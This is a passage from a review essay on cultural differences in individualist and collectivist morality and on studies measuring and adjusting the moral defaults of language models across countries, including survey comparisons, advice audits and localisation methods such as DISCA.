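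The researchers then tested the seven contrasts with 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. They tried to reduce the reference-group problem by asking people to compare the statements with each other instead of comparing themselves with other people. They also included many statements that reversed the meaning of others, because people in some countries are more likely to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

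The results supported some of Markus and Kitayama's claims about North America and East Asia. But groups differed in which kinds of independence and interdependence they emphasised, and these differences were related to wealth and religious heritage as well as individualism. According to the University of Sussex's *Sussex-led research explodes the myth of a “West vs. Rest” cultural divide*, Western groups had much more in common with the rest of the world than psychologists had supposed, and non-Western groups differed more from each other.

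This evidence is much broader than the usual comparison of American and Japanese students, though the count of seven contrasts is not final. In the first study, those contrasts accounted for only 28% of the variation in people's answers. The adults in the second study were convenience samples, many of them friends or relatives of the people who collected the data. The researchers also had to discard nine further groups because they contained duplicated cases that nobody could satisfactorily explain. The statements are about how people see themselves, and only the one in the last row comes close to a moral question.

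### What a passport tells you

Setting these problems aside, suppose two countries really do differ in collectivism by half a standard deviation, a moderate gap that is a little smaller than the one between India and the United States. Suppose also that scores in both countries follow a bell curve with the same spread. If we pick one person at random from each country, how often will the person from the more collectivist country have the higher score?

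On average, that person scores 0.5 higher. But each of them may be well above or below their own country's average, so the difference between them varies more than either score does. Its standard deviation is the square root of 2, or about 1.41, which makes the average lead 0.5 / 1.41, or about 0.35 of a standard deviation. With a normal distribution, the person from the more collectivist country therefore has the higher score 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same calculation gives 77% for someone from Taiwan and an American, and 52% for a Korean and an American.

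An adviser who knows only a user's nationality is in a slightly worse position, because there is no second person to compare. If the adviser assumes that everyone from the more collectivist country is above the midpoint between the two averages, the adviser will be wrong about 40% of them.

Even a correct guess would only be about a general outlook. Suppose this outlook has a correlation of 0.3 with how much people think a daughter owes her parents, and the countries don't differ on that question for any other reason. The gap between the countries would then be 0.3 times 0.5, or 0.15 of a standard deviation, and the person from the more collectivist country would hold the stricter view only 54% of the time. The 0.3 is invented, but any realistic correlation would weaken the guess.

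Nationality may still help predict someone's answer to a particular question, because countries can differ on it for reasons that a collectivism score misses. Indians and Americans, for example, differed clearly over whether a stranger must help with a minor need. Knowing that someone grew up in an orthodox family in Bhubaneswar's temple town helps a good deal in predicting whether she thinks a widow may eat fish, whatever beliefs lie behind that judgement. But that prediction depends on knowing her town and religion, rather than just her nationality.

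Modest gaps can also matter in large populations. With the same gap of 0.5, about 2.3% of people in the less collectivist country score at least two standard deviations above that country's average, while 6.7% of people in the other country reach that level. A charity could reasonably use the averages to decide how many family counsellors to train in each country, even though a counsellor could learn little from them about an individual client.

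### Do members of a society share its morality?

Turiel, Wainryb and the psychologist Charles Helwig have a more basic objection to the contrast. They think people in every society reason about both rights and duties, and that which comes first depends on the situation. Wainryb's *Moral Development in Culture* describes studies from the United States and Canada in which children as young as six or seven thought that freedom of speech and religion were rights everywhere, even where the law denied them. Yet North American children also put obligations first in some situations. Wainryb and Recchia describe the same mixture in supposedly collectivist societies, citing work in which people there defended individual rights against authority.

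Experiments on individualism itself support the same conclusion. Researchers can make people think more about their independence or their ties to others just by having them read a paragraph and circle words such as "I" and "me" or "we" and "us". This would be hard to explain if each person had only the outlook of their culture.

Wainryb also argues that people with more power experience customs differently from people with less, and so come to different views of them. A researcher who asks what "the culture" believes about marriage may learn mostly what husbands believe. In the 1990s, Wainryb and Turiel interviewed members of a Druze community in Israel in which men had authority over their wives and daughters, and found that obeying a custom did not always mean supporting it. Women often thought that a husband's demands were unfair, even when they said that a wife should give in for fear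 of what he might do if she refused.

But people in subordinate positions don't always reject the prevailing norms. In the 1987 study of Bhubaneswar, "Untouchables" as well as Brahmans treated local practices as universal obligations. In Haidt's interviews, poorer adults condemned harmless offences more often than students did. Perhaps people are more likely to object to a rule that puts them under someone else's control than to a rule against eating dogs. Researchers have to ask people what they think of their society's rules rather than infer it from their low position.

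Differences within a country can also be as large as those between countries. In the studies that Oyserman and colleagues combined, African Americans scored 0.31 of a standard deviation higher on individualism than European Americans, a gap about as large as that between Americans and Japanese. Latinos scored about the same as European Americans, and Asian Americans scored slightly lower. Only the Asian American result fit psychologists' common assumption that ethnic minorities in the United States were less individualistic than the majority.

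Wainryb overstates the case, however, when she cites this meta-analysis as confirming that differences between the two kinds of society are neither large nor systematic. The gaps for Taiwan, Nigeria and Israel are large by any ordinary standard, and Americans were less collectivist than people in most of the countries studied. Finding both rights and duties in every society also doesn't show that people in different societies give them similar weight.

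Joan Miller made an objection of this kind in 2001, warning that setting culture aside would yield only "highly general and somewhat vacuous commonalities" in people's moral outlook. Her own research supports her. Indians and Americans both recognised duties to help, but those duties extended further for the Indians, and a theory that covered only what the two groups shared would miss the difference. Wainryb replies that treating each culture as having one point of view also hides diversity, because it leaves out the people who disagree. Both are right about what the other's approach can miss, and a study that reported the spread of answers in each society as well as the average would largely meet both complaints.

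Kitayama has defended the contrast differently. In work that Vignoles and colleagues describe, he and his colleagues argue that independence and interdependence are properties of cultures, and that individuals in the same culture may respond to its expectations in very different ways. They also doubt that people can report these tendencies in a questionnaire, so they measured them indirectly with five tasks. American students were the most independent on these tasks, Japanese students the most interdependent, and two groups of European students in between. Yet a student who behaved independently on one task was no more likely than others to do so on another.

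If Kitayama is right, the questionnaires may have missed a real difference between Japan and the United States. Vignoles and colleagues point out that four groups of students are too few to establish that cultures vary along one dimension, and their own evidence from 55 groups suggests a more complicated pattern. But even if cultures do vary along one dimension, nationality would still be a poor guide to individuals. On Kitayama's account, we shouldn't expect each person to show the national pattern, and someone's behaviour on one task didn't even predict their behaviour on another.

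### Seven kinds of cooperation

People who disagree about priorities may still agree about what is good. The anthropologists Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). Their theory that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation predicts that people everywhere will consider seven kinds of behaviour good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess.

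They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for passages that showed whether people thought such behaviour good or bad. Of 962 such judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could win admiration as a display of dominance. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and they were about equally common across regions of the world.

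This is impressive evidence against the strongest forms of descriptive relativism, which hold that societies might value almost anything. It also fits badly with a sharp division between two kinds of morality, since loyalty to family and respect for property won approval in the same societies. One weakness is that ethnographers often describe a society's official values and may not have recorded what wives or servants said about deferring to superiors.

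People can agree that each of the seven is good and still disagree about what to do when two of them conflict. Indians and Americans presumably approve of helping friends and respecting property, but they disagreed about how much the friend's claim counted in the story of the lost train ticket. When the daughter and her brothers divide their parents' house, returning the favour of her care may conflict with splitting the house equally. Curry and his colleagues found that societies ranked the seven differently.

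An action can also be considered good without being a duty. One community may admire a daughter who gives up her career for her parents, while another condemns a daughter who doesn't, and an ethnographer could record approval of helping relatives in both. The list also leaves out a person's freedom to shape her own life, because the theory is about cooperation. People could therefore endorse all seven items and still disagree about whether the daughter may choose her career.

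## Whose morals do AI systems express when nobody tells them which to follow?

The daughter who asks a chatbot "Should I take the job?" doesn't tell it which values should count. Researchers have used two methods to study how language models respond in such cases. Most ask the model survey questions, such as whether divorce can be justified, and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. This takes little work and gives a human benchmark for every question, but few users ask chatbots survey questions. The other method is to describe a personal dilemma, ask for advice, and score how far the advice favours the individual or the group. This is closer to what the daughter does, but someone has to decide how to score the advice, and the big international surveys don't record what advice people would have given her.

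In early work with the first method, a Harvard team found that OpenAI's GPT models answered the World Values Survey most like people in Western societies (described in MacAndrew, 2026, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*).

### Further out than Sweden

In June 2026, The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 leading models and placed their answers on a "cultural map" of countries. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) explains that the map's horizontal axis runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance of minorities and concern for civil rights and the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and family, to secular ones, which include support for the right to abortion and euthanasia. Muslim countries tend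 to be at the bottom left, Protestant European countries on the right, and Catholic ones such as Italy near the middle.

All but one of the models were in the right-hand half of the chart. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further right than Sweden, the rightmost country. On the other axis, the most secular model was from DeepSeek, and the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country, according to Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*. No model came close to the averages for Latin America or Africa.

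The exception was Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931. Its answers were more conservative and less secular than those of the other models, though less traditional than the averages for African and Latin American countries.

A model can be more extreme than every country on earth and still give common answers, because a country's position is an average of people who disagree. Suppose 60% of a country's people rate the justifiability of divorce 9 out of 10 and the other 40% rate it 3. The country's average is 6.6. A model that always gives the majority's answer will score 9 and look far more liberal than the country, although most people there agree with it. Some models may therefore be further out than Sweden even though all their answers are common among Swedes.

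The map also measures individualistic moral reasoning only indirectly. A woman can be tolerant, secular and worried about the climate and still think she must look after her father. The World Values Survey asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, but we can't tell from a model's position on the map how it would answer.

### Do Chinese models have Chinese values?

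The Chinese government requires models made in China to reflect "socialist core values", which could make their defaults differ from those of American models. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models from each country a moral questionnaire and part of the World Values Survey, 20 times each. Respondents to the questionnaire rate how well 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity describe them. The survey questions are about whether 19 actions, such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, can be justified. The researchers also had questionnaire answers from about 500 people in each country and survey answers from more than 2,000 in each.

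Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers first adjusted each set of ratings to have the same average and spread. They then calculated a similarity score that works like a correlation. A score of 1 means a person and a model have the same pattern of high and low ratings, and 0 means their patterns are unrelated.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and the models' country of origin made no detectable difference. Asking the questions in Chinese or telling the models they were from China narrowed the gaps only slightly.

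The moral questionnaire result is harder to interpret because even the Chinese participants' average was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. Chinese participants may have disagreed with each other more, which would make any single set of answers a poor match for them. This can't fully explain the models' results, because the difference in similarity was considerably larger for each model than for the Chinese average. The World Values Survey result is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

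The answers also don't show a simple preference for the individual over the group. When the researchers left out the statements about care, the gap on the moral questionnaire shrank by about a third, because models and Americans both rated these statements very high and Chinese participants gave them average ratings. When they left out loyalty or authority, the gap grew. If the models' default were simply individualistic, we would expect loyalty and authority to separate them from the Chinese participants. Only some of the differences on the World Values Survey have much to do with individual choice: the models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits without being entitled to them.

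An earlier study that Haslett and colleagues discuss found that two American models expressed individualist values and two Chinese models expressed collectivist ones. It compared the models with only one group of people, 30 Chinese students, so it couldn't show whether either pair was closer to Americans or to Chinese people. Chinese models could be somewhat more collectivist than American ones and still be closer to Americans than to Chinese people.

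Haslett's comparison included only two countries, so we also shouldn't conclude that the models have American values. In The Economist's test, some models were further out than any country, including the United States.

### Which Europeans do models agree with?

National averages hide differences within countries, which were as large as the differences between countries in some of the research on human morality. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) of Ghent University therefore compared models with individuals. They used European Social Survey answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, and asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral the same questions about values and opinions. They asked each model every question 20 times, always in English, and used its most frequent answer.

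For every question, they calculated how close the model's answer was to each person's:

agreement = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of possible answers)

If a woman chooses 5 on a six-point scale and the model chooses 2, the distance is 3 and the agreement is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. Average agreement across all questions and people ranged from 0.58 for some models to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7.

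Agreement was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, with a difference of about 0.09, or about half a point on a six-point question. Across the whole sample, models agreed more with people who were better educated, richer and less religious. Agreement was 0.05 lower for Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians than for Protestants, and almost 0.04 lower for people struggling on their household income than for those living comfortably. Women agreed with the models slightly more than men did. People on farms or in the countryside agreed with the models more than people in big cities did, so the pattern isn't simply that models agree with cosmopolitan city-dwellers.

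Wightman and colleagues checked whether Sweden scored higher than Bulgaria only because it has more graduates and fewer poor people. They reweighted each country's sample to give them all roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. This reduced the spread between countries by 1% to 15%, depending on the model, so something else about living in Sweden brings people closer to the models.

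Country alone accounted for between 7% and 28% of the variation in how much individuals agreed with a model. Fifteen personal characteristics, including religion, education and income, together accounted for a similar share, and adding country raised it to between 28% and 43%. More than half of the variation therefore remained unexplained. A devout, poor Bulgarian is more likely than a secular, rich Swede to disagree with a chatbot's answers, but there will be many exceptions.

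A model can also score high without sharing a person's values. On a five-point scale, a model that always chooses 3 is never more than two points from anyone, so its agreement is at least 0.6 whatever the person believes. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model tended to choose the middle and had the two highest average scores. Wightman and colleagues found that people's tendency to choose extreme answers did not explain their main results, but it could account for part of the pattern for these two models.

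### The eldest child's job abroad

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, used the second method. One of the study's ten dilemmas is almost the same as the daughter's. An eldest child has a career opportunity in another country, the parents are ageing and struggling, and the extended family says it is the eldest's duty to stay. Others concern an arranged marriage, a husband who wants his wife to give up her career, a manager's bad decision, and a relative who is harming people outside the family. Each ends with the question "What should I do?"

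Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 answers to the dilemmas, which were posed in English or in the main language of one of nine other countries, sometimes with a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores.

The headline result is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people's values in the same countries, with the largest gap in Nigeria and a gap in the opposite direction in Japan. To calculate these gaps, Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to a question in the most recent World Values Survey and subtracted the country's average answer from the score for the advice. But most of the questions are the wrong ones, as a comparison with the World Values Survey's own questionnaire shows:

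| Question | What the audit used it to measure | What it asks about | Dilemmas affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in one's life | 2 |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | 2 |
| Q45 | Attitudes to divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | 2 |
| Q71 | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government | 3 |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | 1 |

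Only Q6 matches, so eight of the ten dilemmas have an irrelevant benchmark. The catalogue entries for Q45 in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) and for Q71 in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) show that the labels in the survey's data files agree with the questionnaire. The figures suggest that Jeripity Venkata used the wrong data, because Indians come out slightly more accepting than Germans on the supposed measure of attitudes to divorce, though the paper may have used the right data and printed the wrong question numbers.

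We therefore can't reliably judge how far the advice departs from local values using the 0.76, the gaps for Nigeria and Japan, or the ranking of topics by size of gap. Even with the right questions, the scores wouldn't have been comparable, because 3 out of 5 for the importance of religion isn't the same amount of collectivism as 3 out of 5 for a piece of advice.

The scores for the advice itself don't depend on the survey. Each figure in the table averages 30 answers, and 3 means balanced.

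| User's country | Local language, country not stated | Local language, country stated | English, country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (English only) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
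| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |

Americans who wrote in English without naming their country got advice that averaged 4.23. The advice was on the individualist side of the scale for every country except India, where it was about balanced. Japan's scores were close to China's and South Korea's. Naming the country made the advice less individualist for most of the nine countries, but not for Brazil or Germany.

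Language had a smaller and less consistent effect. When users stated their country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. The first two results are statistically significant individually, but neither would remain so after a standard correction for running three tests. Some of the effect may come from the machine translation of the dilemmas.

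The two judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.575, so one judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. Averaging 30 answers removes much of the random disagreement, but not a bias that both judges share. Both are language models and may have the same leanings as the models they judged. Their instructions also named the user's country, so the judges might have scored identical advice differently for a Nigerian and an American. When the dilemmas didn't state a country, the Nigerian and American versions were the same English text, and the scores were 4.17 and 4.23, so knowing the country seems to have made little difference to the judges in this case.

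More seriously, the scale may not measure individualism. In several stories, the user has already said what they want. The wife does not want to give up her career, and a student hates the degree course and feels "suffocated every day". An adviser from any culture might favour what the person asking wants. In another story, a doctor has recommended that someone with severe anxiety see a therapist, but the family objects. Advice to see the therapist may just be good medical advice. Reporting a relative who is harming strangers also fits impartial morality better than individualism. Asking people in Lagos or Mexico City to respond to the same stories would show whether the models' advice is unusual there.

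### Where the defaults could come from

Of the three likely causes, training text has the best evidence. The most striking evidence is Talkie, whose developers changed the training text and got a more traditional model. But Talkie is only one model, and it may differ from the others in more than its training text.

Differences between languages also suggest that training text affects a model's answers. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models 260 questions from the World Values Survey in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. Since the same company trained a given model for all three languages, the most obvious explanation is that people write different things in each. Jurnalul's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică clară* reports that a study in Nature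 found a model's answers tended to be closer to the government's position for countries with little press freedom, as one would expect if official sources supply much of the text there.

Han and Liu's result is compatible with the small effect of language that Haslett and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A model's answers can change a good deal when the questions are in Chinese without becoming much more like Chinese people's answers.

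Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English, which may help explain why Chinese models resemble Americans. It is a weaker explanation for why some models are more extreme than any English-speaking country. Models might exaggerate the majority view in their training text, or post-training might make them more extreme.

Post-training is a plausible source of the models' morals, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. The Economist names it as one way subjective judgements enter a model. Haslett and colleagues point out that developers commonly train models to be harmless, which is close to care, the subject that contributed most to the difference between the models and Chinese participants. In The Economist's test, DeepSeek's R1 was very close to OpenAI's GPT-4o but far from DeepSeek's own V4 Flash, according to the investor Tunguz (2026).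 Two models from one company probably share a lot of training text, so the difference may come from later training, although outsiders don't know how much the text changed. A direct test would put the same questions to one model before and after post-training, but neither Haslett's team nor Wightman's did this.

Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged DeepSeek did. This would help explain why a model's country of origin makes so little difference, but not how the American models acquired their defaults. Haslett and colleagues call their whole account of causes speculative because companies keep their training data secret.

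The evidence is weakest for the explanation that developers' written principles are responsible. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude's advice is individualist partly because the principles Anthropic uses in post-training encourage personal autonomy. But the average scores of Claude and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.03 points, while Gemini's was more than 0.4 lower. The wrong survey questions don't affect these differences, because all three models faced the same dilemmas and were compared with the same benchmarks. If Anthropic's principles made Claude's advice individualist, something at OpenAI must have had the same effect on GPT-5.4's, perhaps similar principles or similar text.

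Jurnalul reports that models made in China avoid or limit answers about Taiwan's independence and Tiananmen Square, but that many give progressive answers about same-sex marriage. Developers can apparently follow the Chinese government's written rules by controlling what a model says about a short list of topics, without changing its general moral default.

### How reliable are these tests?

Models vary widely in how consistently they answer the same question. In the Ghent study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times to 77% of the questions it answered, while DeepSeek's V4 did so for 15%. On average, about five of V4's 20 answers to a question differed from its most common one. An experiment that asked each question once might have reported quite different values for V4. Wightman and colleagues found that the differences between groups of people remained when they allowed for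 this variation, although the agreement scores changed considerably.

Refusals also distort the results. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions, because at least one model never answered them. Haslett's study left five of its 20 models out of the main World Values Survey comparison because they always refused at least one question, such as the one about abortion. Some of these models answered once the researchers gave them a nationality. Researchers may therefore know least about a model's default answers to the questions that most divide societies.

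The format of the question also matters. Haslett and colleagues told the models to respond only with a number, which ruled out answers such as "it depends on the circumstances". Wightman and colleagues named a scale but did not otherwise restrict the answer, and then extracted a number from whatever the model wrote. Neither format is obviously better, because the first can elicit a view from a model that would normally give none, and the second requires researchers to interpret long answers, although the extracted numbers matched a human reader's on about 98% of the answers checked.

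The choice of questions can change the conclusion. On the full set of questions in the Ghent study, a person's country explained about as much of their agreement with a model as all their personal characteristics did, or more. On the 21 questions about abstract personal values, country explained much less for most of the models. Someone who read only this second result would think that nationality hardly mattered. People can also share a lot in the abstract while disagreeing about policy, which a reader might overlook if they saw only the first result.

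Models' training data probably also includes the World Values Survey, since its questions and results have been public for decades. A model's answers might therefore reproduce patterns in the published results and show little of what it would say to someone who needed advice. Wightman and colleagues chose the European survey partly to reduce this risk, but that survey has been running since 2002 and may be in the training data too.

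A model's survey answers and its advice could also disagree, just as a man who tells an interviewer that children must look after their parents may tell his own daughter to take the job. Testing the same models with both methods on the same moral question would show how well their survey answers predict their advice. The World Values Survey's question about long-term care and the story of the eldest child would make a good pair.

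Finally, researchers test defaults in a fresh conversation so that earlier chats don't influence the answer. Il Post observes that general questions usually get cautious, balanced replies, and that users who press harder can get firmer ones. The daughter may have been telling the same chatbot about her parents for months before she asks about the job, so its answer may depend more on how she has described them than on any default.

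## Can an AI system be made to follow a community's moral norms?

A company that dislikes its chatbot's moral default can try to change it. Suppose it wants the chatbot to give the daughter with the job offer an answer that fits the norms of her parents' village. Whether the company could do this is a technical question, separate from the moral question of whether it would be good for her. Feasibility depends partly on what would count as success, since the villagers don't all agree.

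### Three targets

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three targets that a developer could aim for:

- **Presenting the range of reasonable answers.** The chatbot explains why many villagers would expect the daughter to stay and why others would tell her to go and send money home. It leaves out answers that hardly anyone would defend.
- **Following a chosen outlook on request.** The daughter asks what the village priest would say, and gets an answer that he would recognise as his own.
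- **Matching the spread of answers in a population.** If 60% of villagers would tell her to stay, the chatbot says "stay" in 60% of conversations and "go" in the rest.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the last target as a formula:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Under this approach, the probability that a model gives a particular answer to a question should be close to the share of people in a given group who give that answer. This is useful for researchers who want to try out a survey on simulated people. But such a model would be a strange adviser, because two daughters with the same problem could get opposite answers, one that she must stay and the other that she is free to go.

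Presenting the range of reasonable answers avoids this, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and including only answers that reach a minimum level of support. If the developer sets that minimum too low, fringe opinions get the same space as widely held ones.

Following a chosen outlook is closest to what people usually mean by localisation. The answer has to be faithful to that outlook, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that a change in the answer doesn't show that it is. A chatbot might change its advice whenever a prompt contains the word "India" and still say little that most Indians would accept.

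### Writing in the local language

The simplest method is to ask the question in the community's own language, without adding anything about the community. The hope is that the model has learned Hindi speakers' morals, for example, from what they have written in Hindi. The model's answers change with the language, but they don't reliably get closer to the answers that speakers of that language give.

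*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models on 63 survey questions in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular country's perspective. In every language, the models' answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Telling the models to answer from a country's perspective improved the match with its people's answers more than using its language did. Doing both was no better than giving the instruction in English.

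Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini whether acts such as divorce, bribery and political violence can be justified. They asked in the languages that interviewers had used to put the same questions to people in each country. The model matched people best in English-speaking and Western European countries, and its answers made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are. It condemned bribery and cheating on taxes almost totally in every language, more strictly than people do. On some other topics it is hard to tell whether the model was stricter or more permissive than people, because the researchers interpret deviations with the same sign both ways. They also tested only one model, which is now fairly old.

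Newer models have a similar problem. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 open models' verdicts in six languages with the majority judgments of each language's speakers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Some of this gap may arise because the models understand Hindi less well, not because they apply foreign morals. The best-performing model's explanations referred mainly to consequences in five of the languages and to duty in Hindi, where the models matched people's verdicts worst.

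Language could affect how a model interprets a story or how it reasons about the story. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated these effects by mixing English and Chinese, such as by giving a model an English story and telling it to reason in Chinese. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese.

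Across nine models and 847 dilemmas from an English-language internet forum, switching the language the models reasoned in changed the share of people they condemned by about 7.2 percentage points, while switching the language of the story changed it by 3.5 points. The figures for 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese source were almost the same. But these are net changes. Individual verdicts flipped about as often when the story's language changed as when the reasoning language did, and usually more often on the Chinese dilemmas, so many of the flips caused by the story's language must have cancelled out.

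The models were mostly more lenient in Chinese, but the ranking of the considerations that influenced their verdicts barely changed. They seem to have applied the same priorities less strictly instead of adopting Chinese ones. The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the effect of language, because the instruction described the model as "a native Chinese speaker". Some of the effect may come from playing that role, and some from the models' reasoning in Chinese being only about a quarter as long.

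Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested one reason why language might matter. People who live with corrupt officials may write about bribery differently from people who don't, and a model could learn this from their text. In the first of two preregistered studies, with nine languages and six models, he found no sign of this effect. In the second, the models' answers differed more between languages on stories that hinted at bad institutions than on stories about private life. However, the main planned comparison, between stories that hinted at bad institutions and stories that named them, was not statistically significant.

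### Naming the country

A developer can also add a sentence naming the country to the prompt, which takes almost no effort. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, using four models, 13 countries and 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They told the model that the user was from a given country, asked it to answer as someone from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

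They measured the distance between the model's answer and the country's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer each method brought the model, compared with its plain answer in English. A minus sign means the model moved further away.

| Model | Starting distance (approx.) | Local language only | "The user is from..." | "Answer as someone from..." | "Predict how someone from... would answer" |
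|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translation alone brought a tiny improvement in the match for Gemini, but for the other models it made no difference or made the match worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but it closed only about a fifth of the distance for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and about a tenth for Qwen. Telling Qwen which country the user came from changed its answers a lot, by 0.169 on the same scale, but left them slightly further from those of people from that country.

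The remaining distance makes the models look worse than they are, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with the whole spread of answers in a country. If people split 70 to 30 on a yes-or-no question, even the best single answer is 0.3 away from that spread.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini evidently contain more information about other countries than they use when role-playing someone from there. A developer could draw on that information by first asking the model to predict local views and then telling it to take the prediction into account. But the gains from asking for predictions came mainly on subjects such as religion and gender roles, where differences between countries are well known. The models did much worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, naming the country changed the advice for most countries, but the audit couldn't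 show whether local people would have agreed with the advice.

### Describing the community's values

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) distinguishes prompts that give only a country from prompts that also describe a person's background or values. With only a country, the model must rely on what it already associates with that country, while a description gives it more information. One prompt of the second kind, in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), begins "You are Aarav, a person from India" and then gives Aarav opinions based on the most common survey answers in India, such as that children need to learn to think for themselves.

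A description like this may have almost no effect. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Phi-4 a paragraph about the average values of each of 20 countries. Each paragraph was written in the local language and covered ten topics, including religion, trust in strangers and national pride. They then asked the model whom a self-driving car should spare. The distance between the model's answers and the preferences of people in those countries was 0.452 with the paragraph and 0.454 without it.

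The paragraph may have failed because it described the wrong things. A model can infer little about whom people would save in a crash from the fact that they are proud of their country and fairly happy. Dao-Sy and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method on questions about social norms, and it lost its advantage once the prompt stated the relevant value or rule. A developer might therefore do better to ask the villagers what they think about caring for parents and write down their answers than to summarise their outlook on life.

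### Adjusting the answer: a worked case

Dao-Sy and colleagues' own method, called DISCA, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its scores for the possible answers. It doesn't work directly with services that return only text. For each country, it goes through five steps:

1. Use the World Values Survey to write descriptions of four simulated people: a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older adult and an average citizen.
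2. Put the dilemma to the model without a description and then with each of the four, recording how strongly it favours one option over the other.
3. Move the model's original score towards the average of the four.
4. Search for small improvements that none of the four would strongly object to. Run the search twice, and keep less of the result the more the two runs disagree.
5. Blend the score with a running average of the scores for the same country's earlier dilemmas.

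The idea is that a divided panel is an unreliable guide, so the model should follow it less closely. Suppose the model's score needs to move by Δ to match the country. Each of N simulated people gives a score that misses the country's true position by a random error with variance τ². The best fraction of the panel's suggested move to make is then:

γ* = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N)

If the score needs to move by Δ = 2 and four simulated people each have an error variance of 4, the fraction is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If they disagree more and the variance is 16, the fraction falls to 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. Nobody knows Δ in advance, so DISCA can only imitate the formula. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, but all four simulated people come from the same model, so they may share its misconceptions about Vietnam and agree closely on a wrong answer.

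The researchers tested DISCA on a multilingual version of the Moral Machine's dilemmas, using 310 per country. For six preferences, such as sparing the young over the old, they compared how often the model and the human players chose each side. They combined the six differences into one misalignment score, where 0 is a perfect match. A score of 0.454 is equivalent to the model differing from the human players by about 19 percentage points on every preference. The table gives the results for Phi-4.

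| Method | Misalignment |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.454 |
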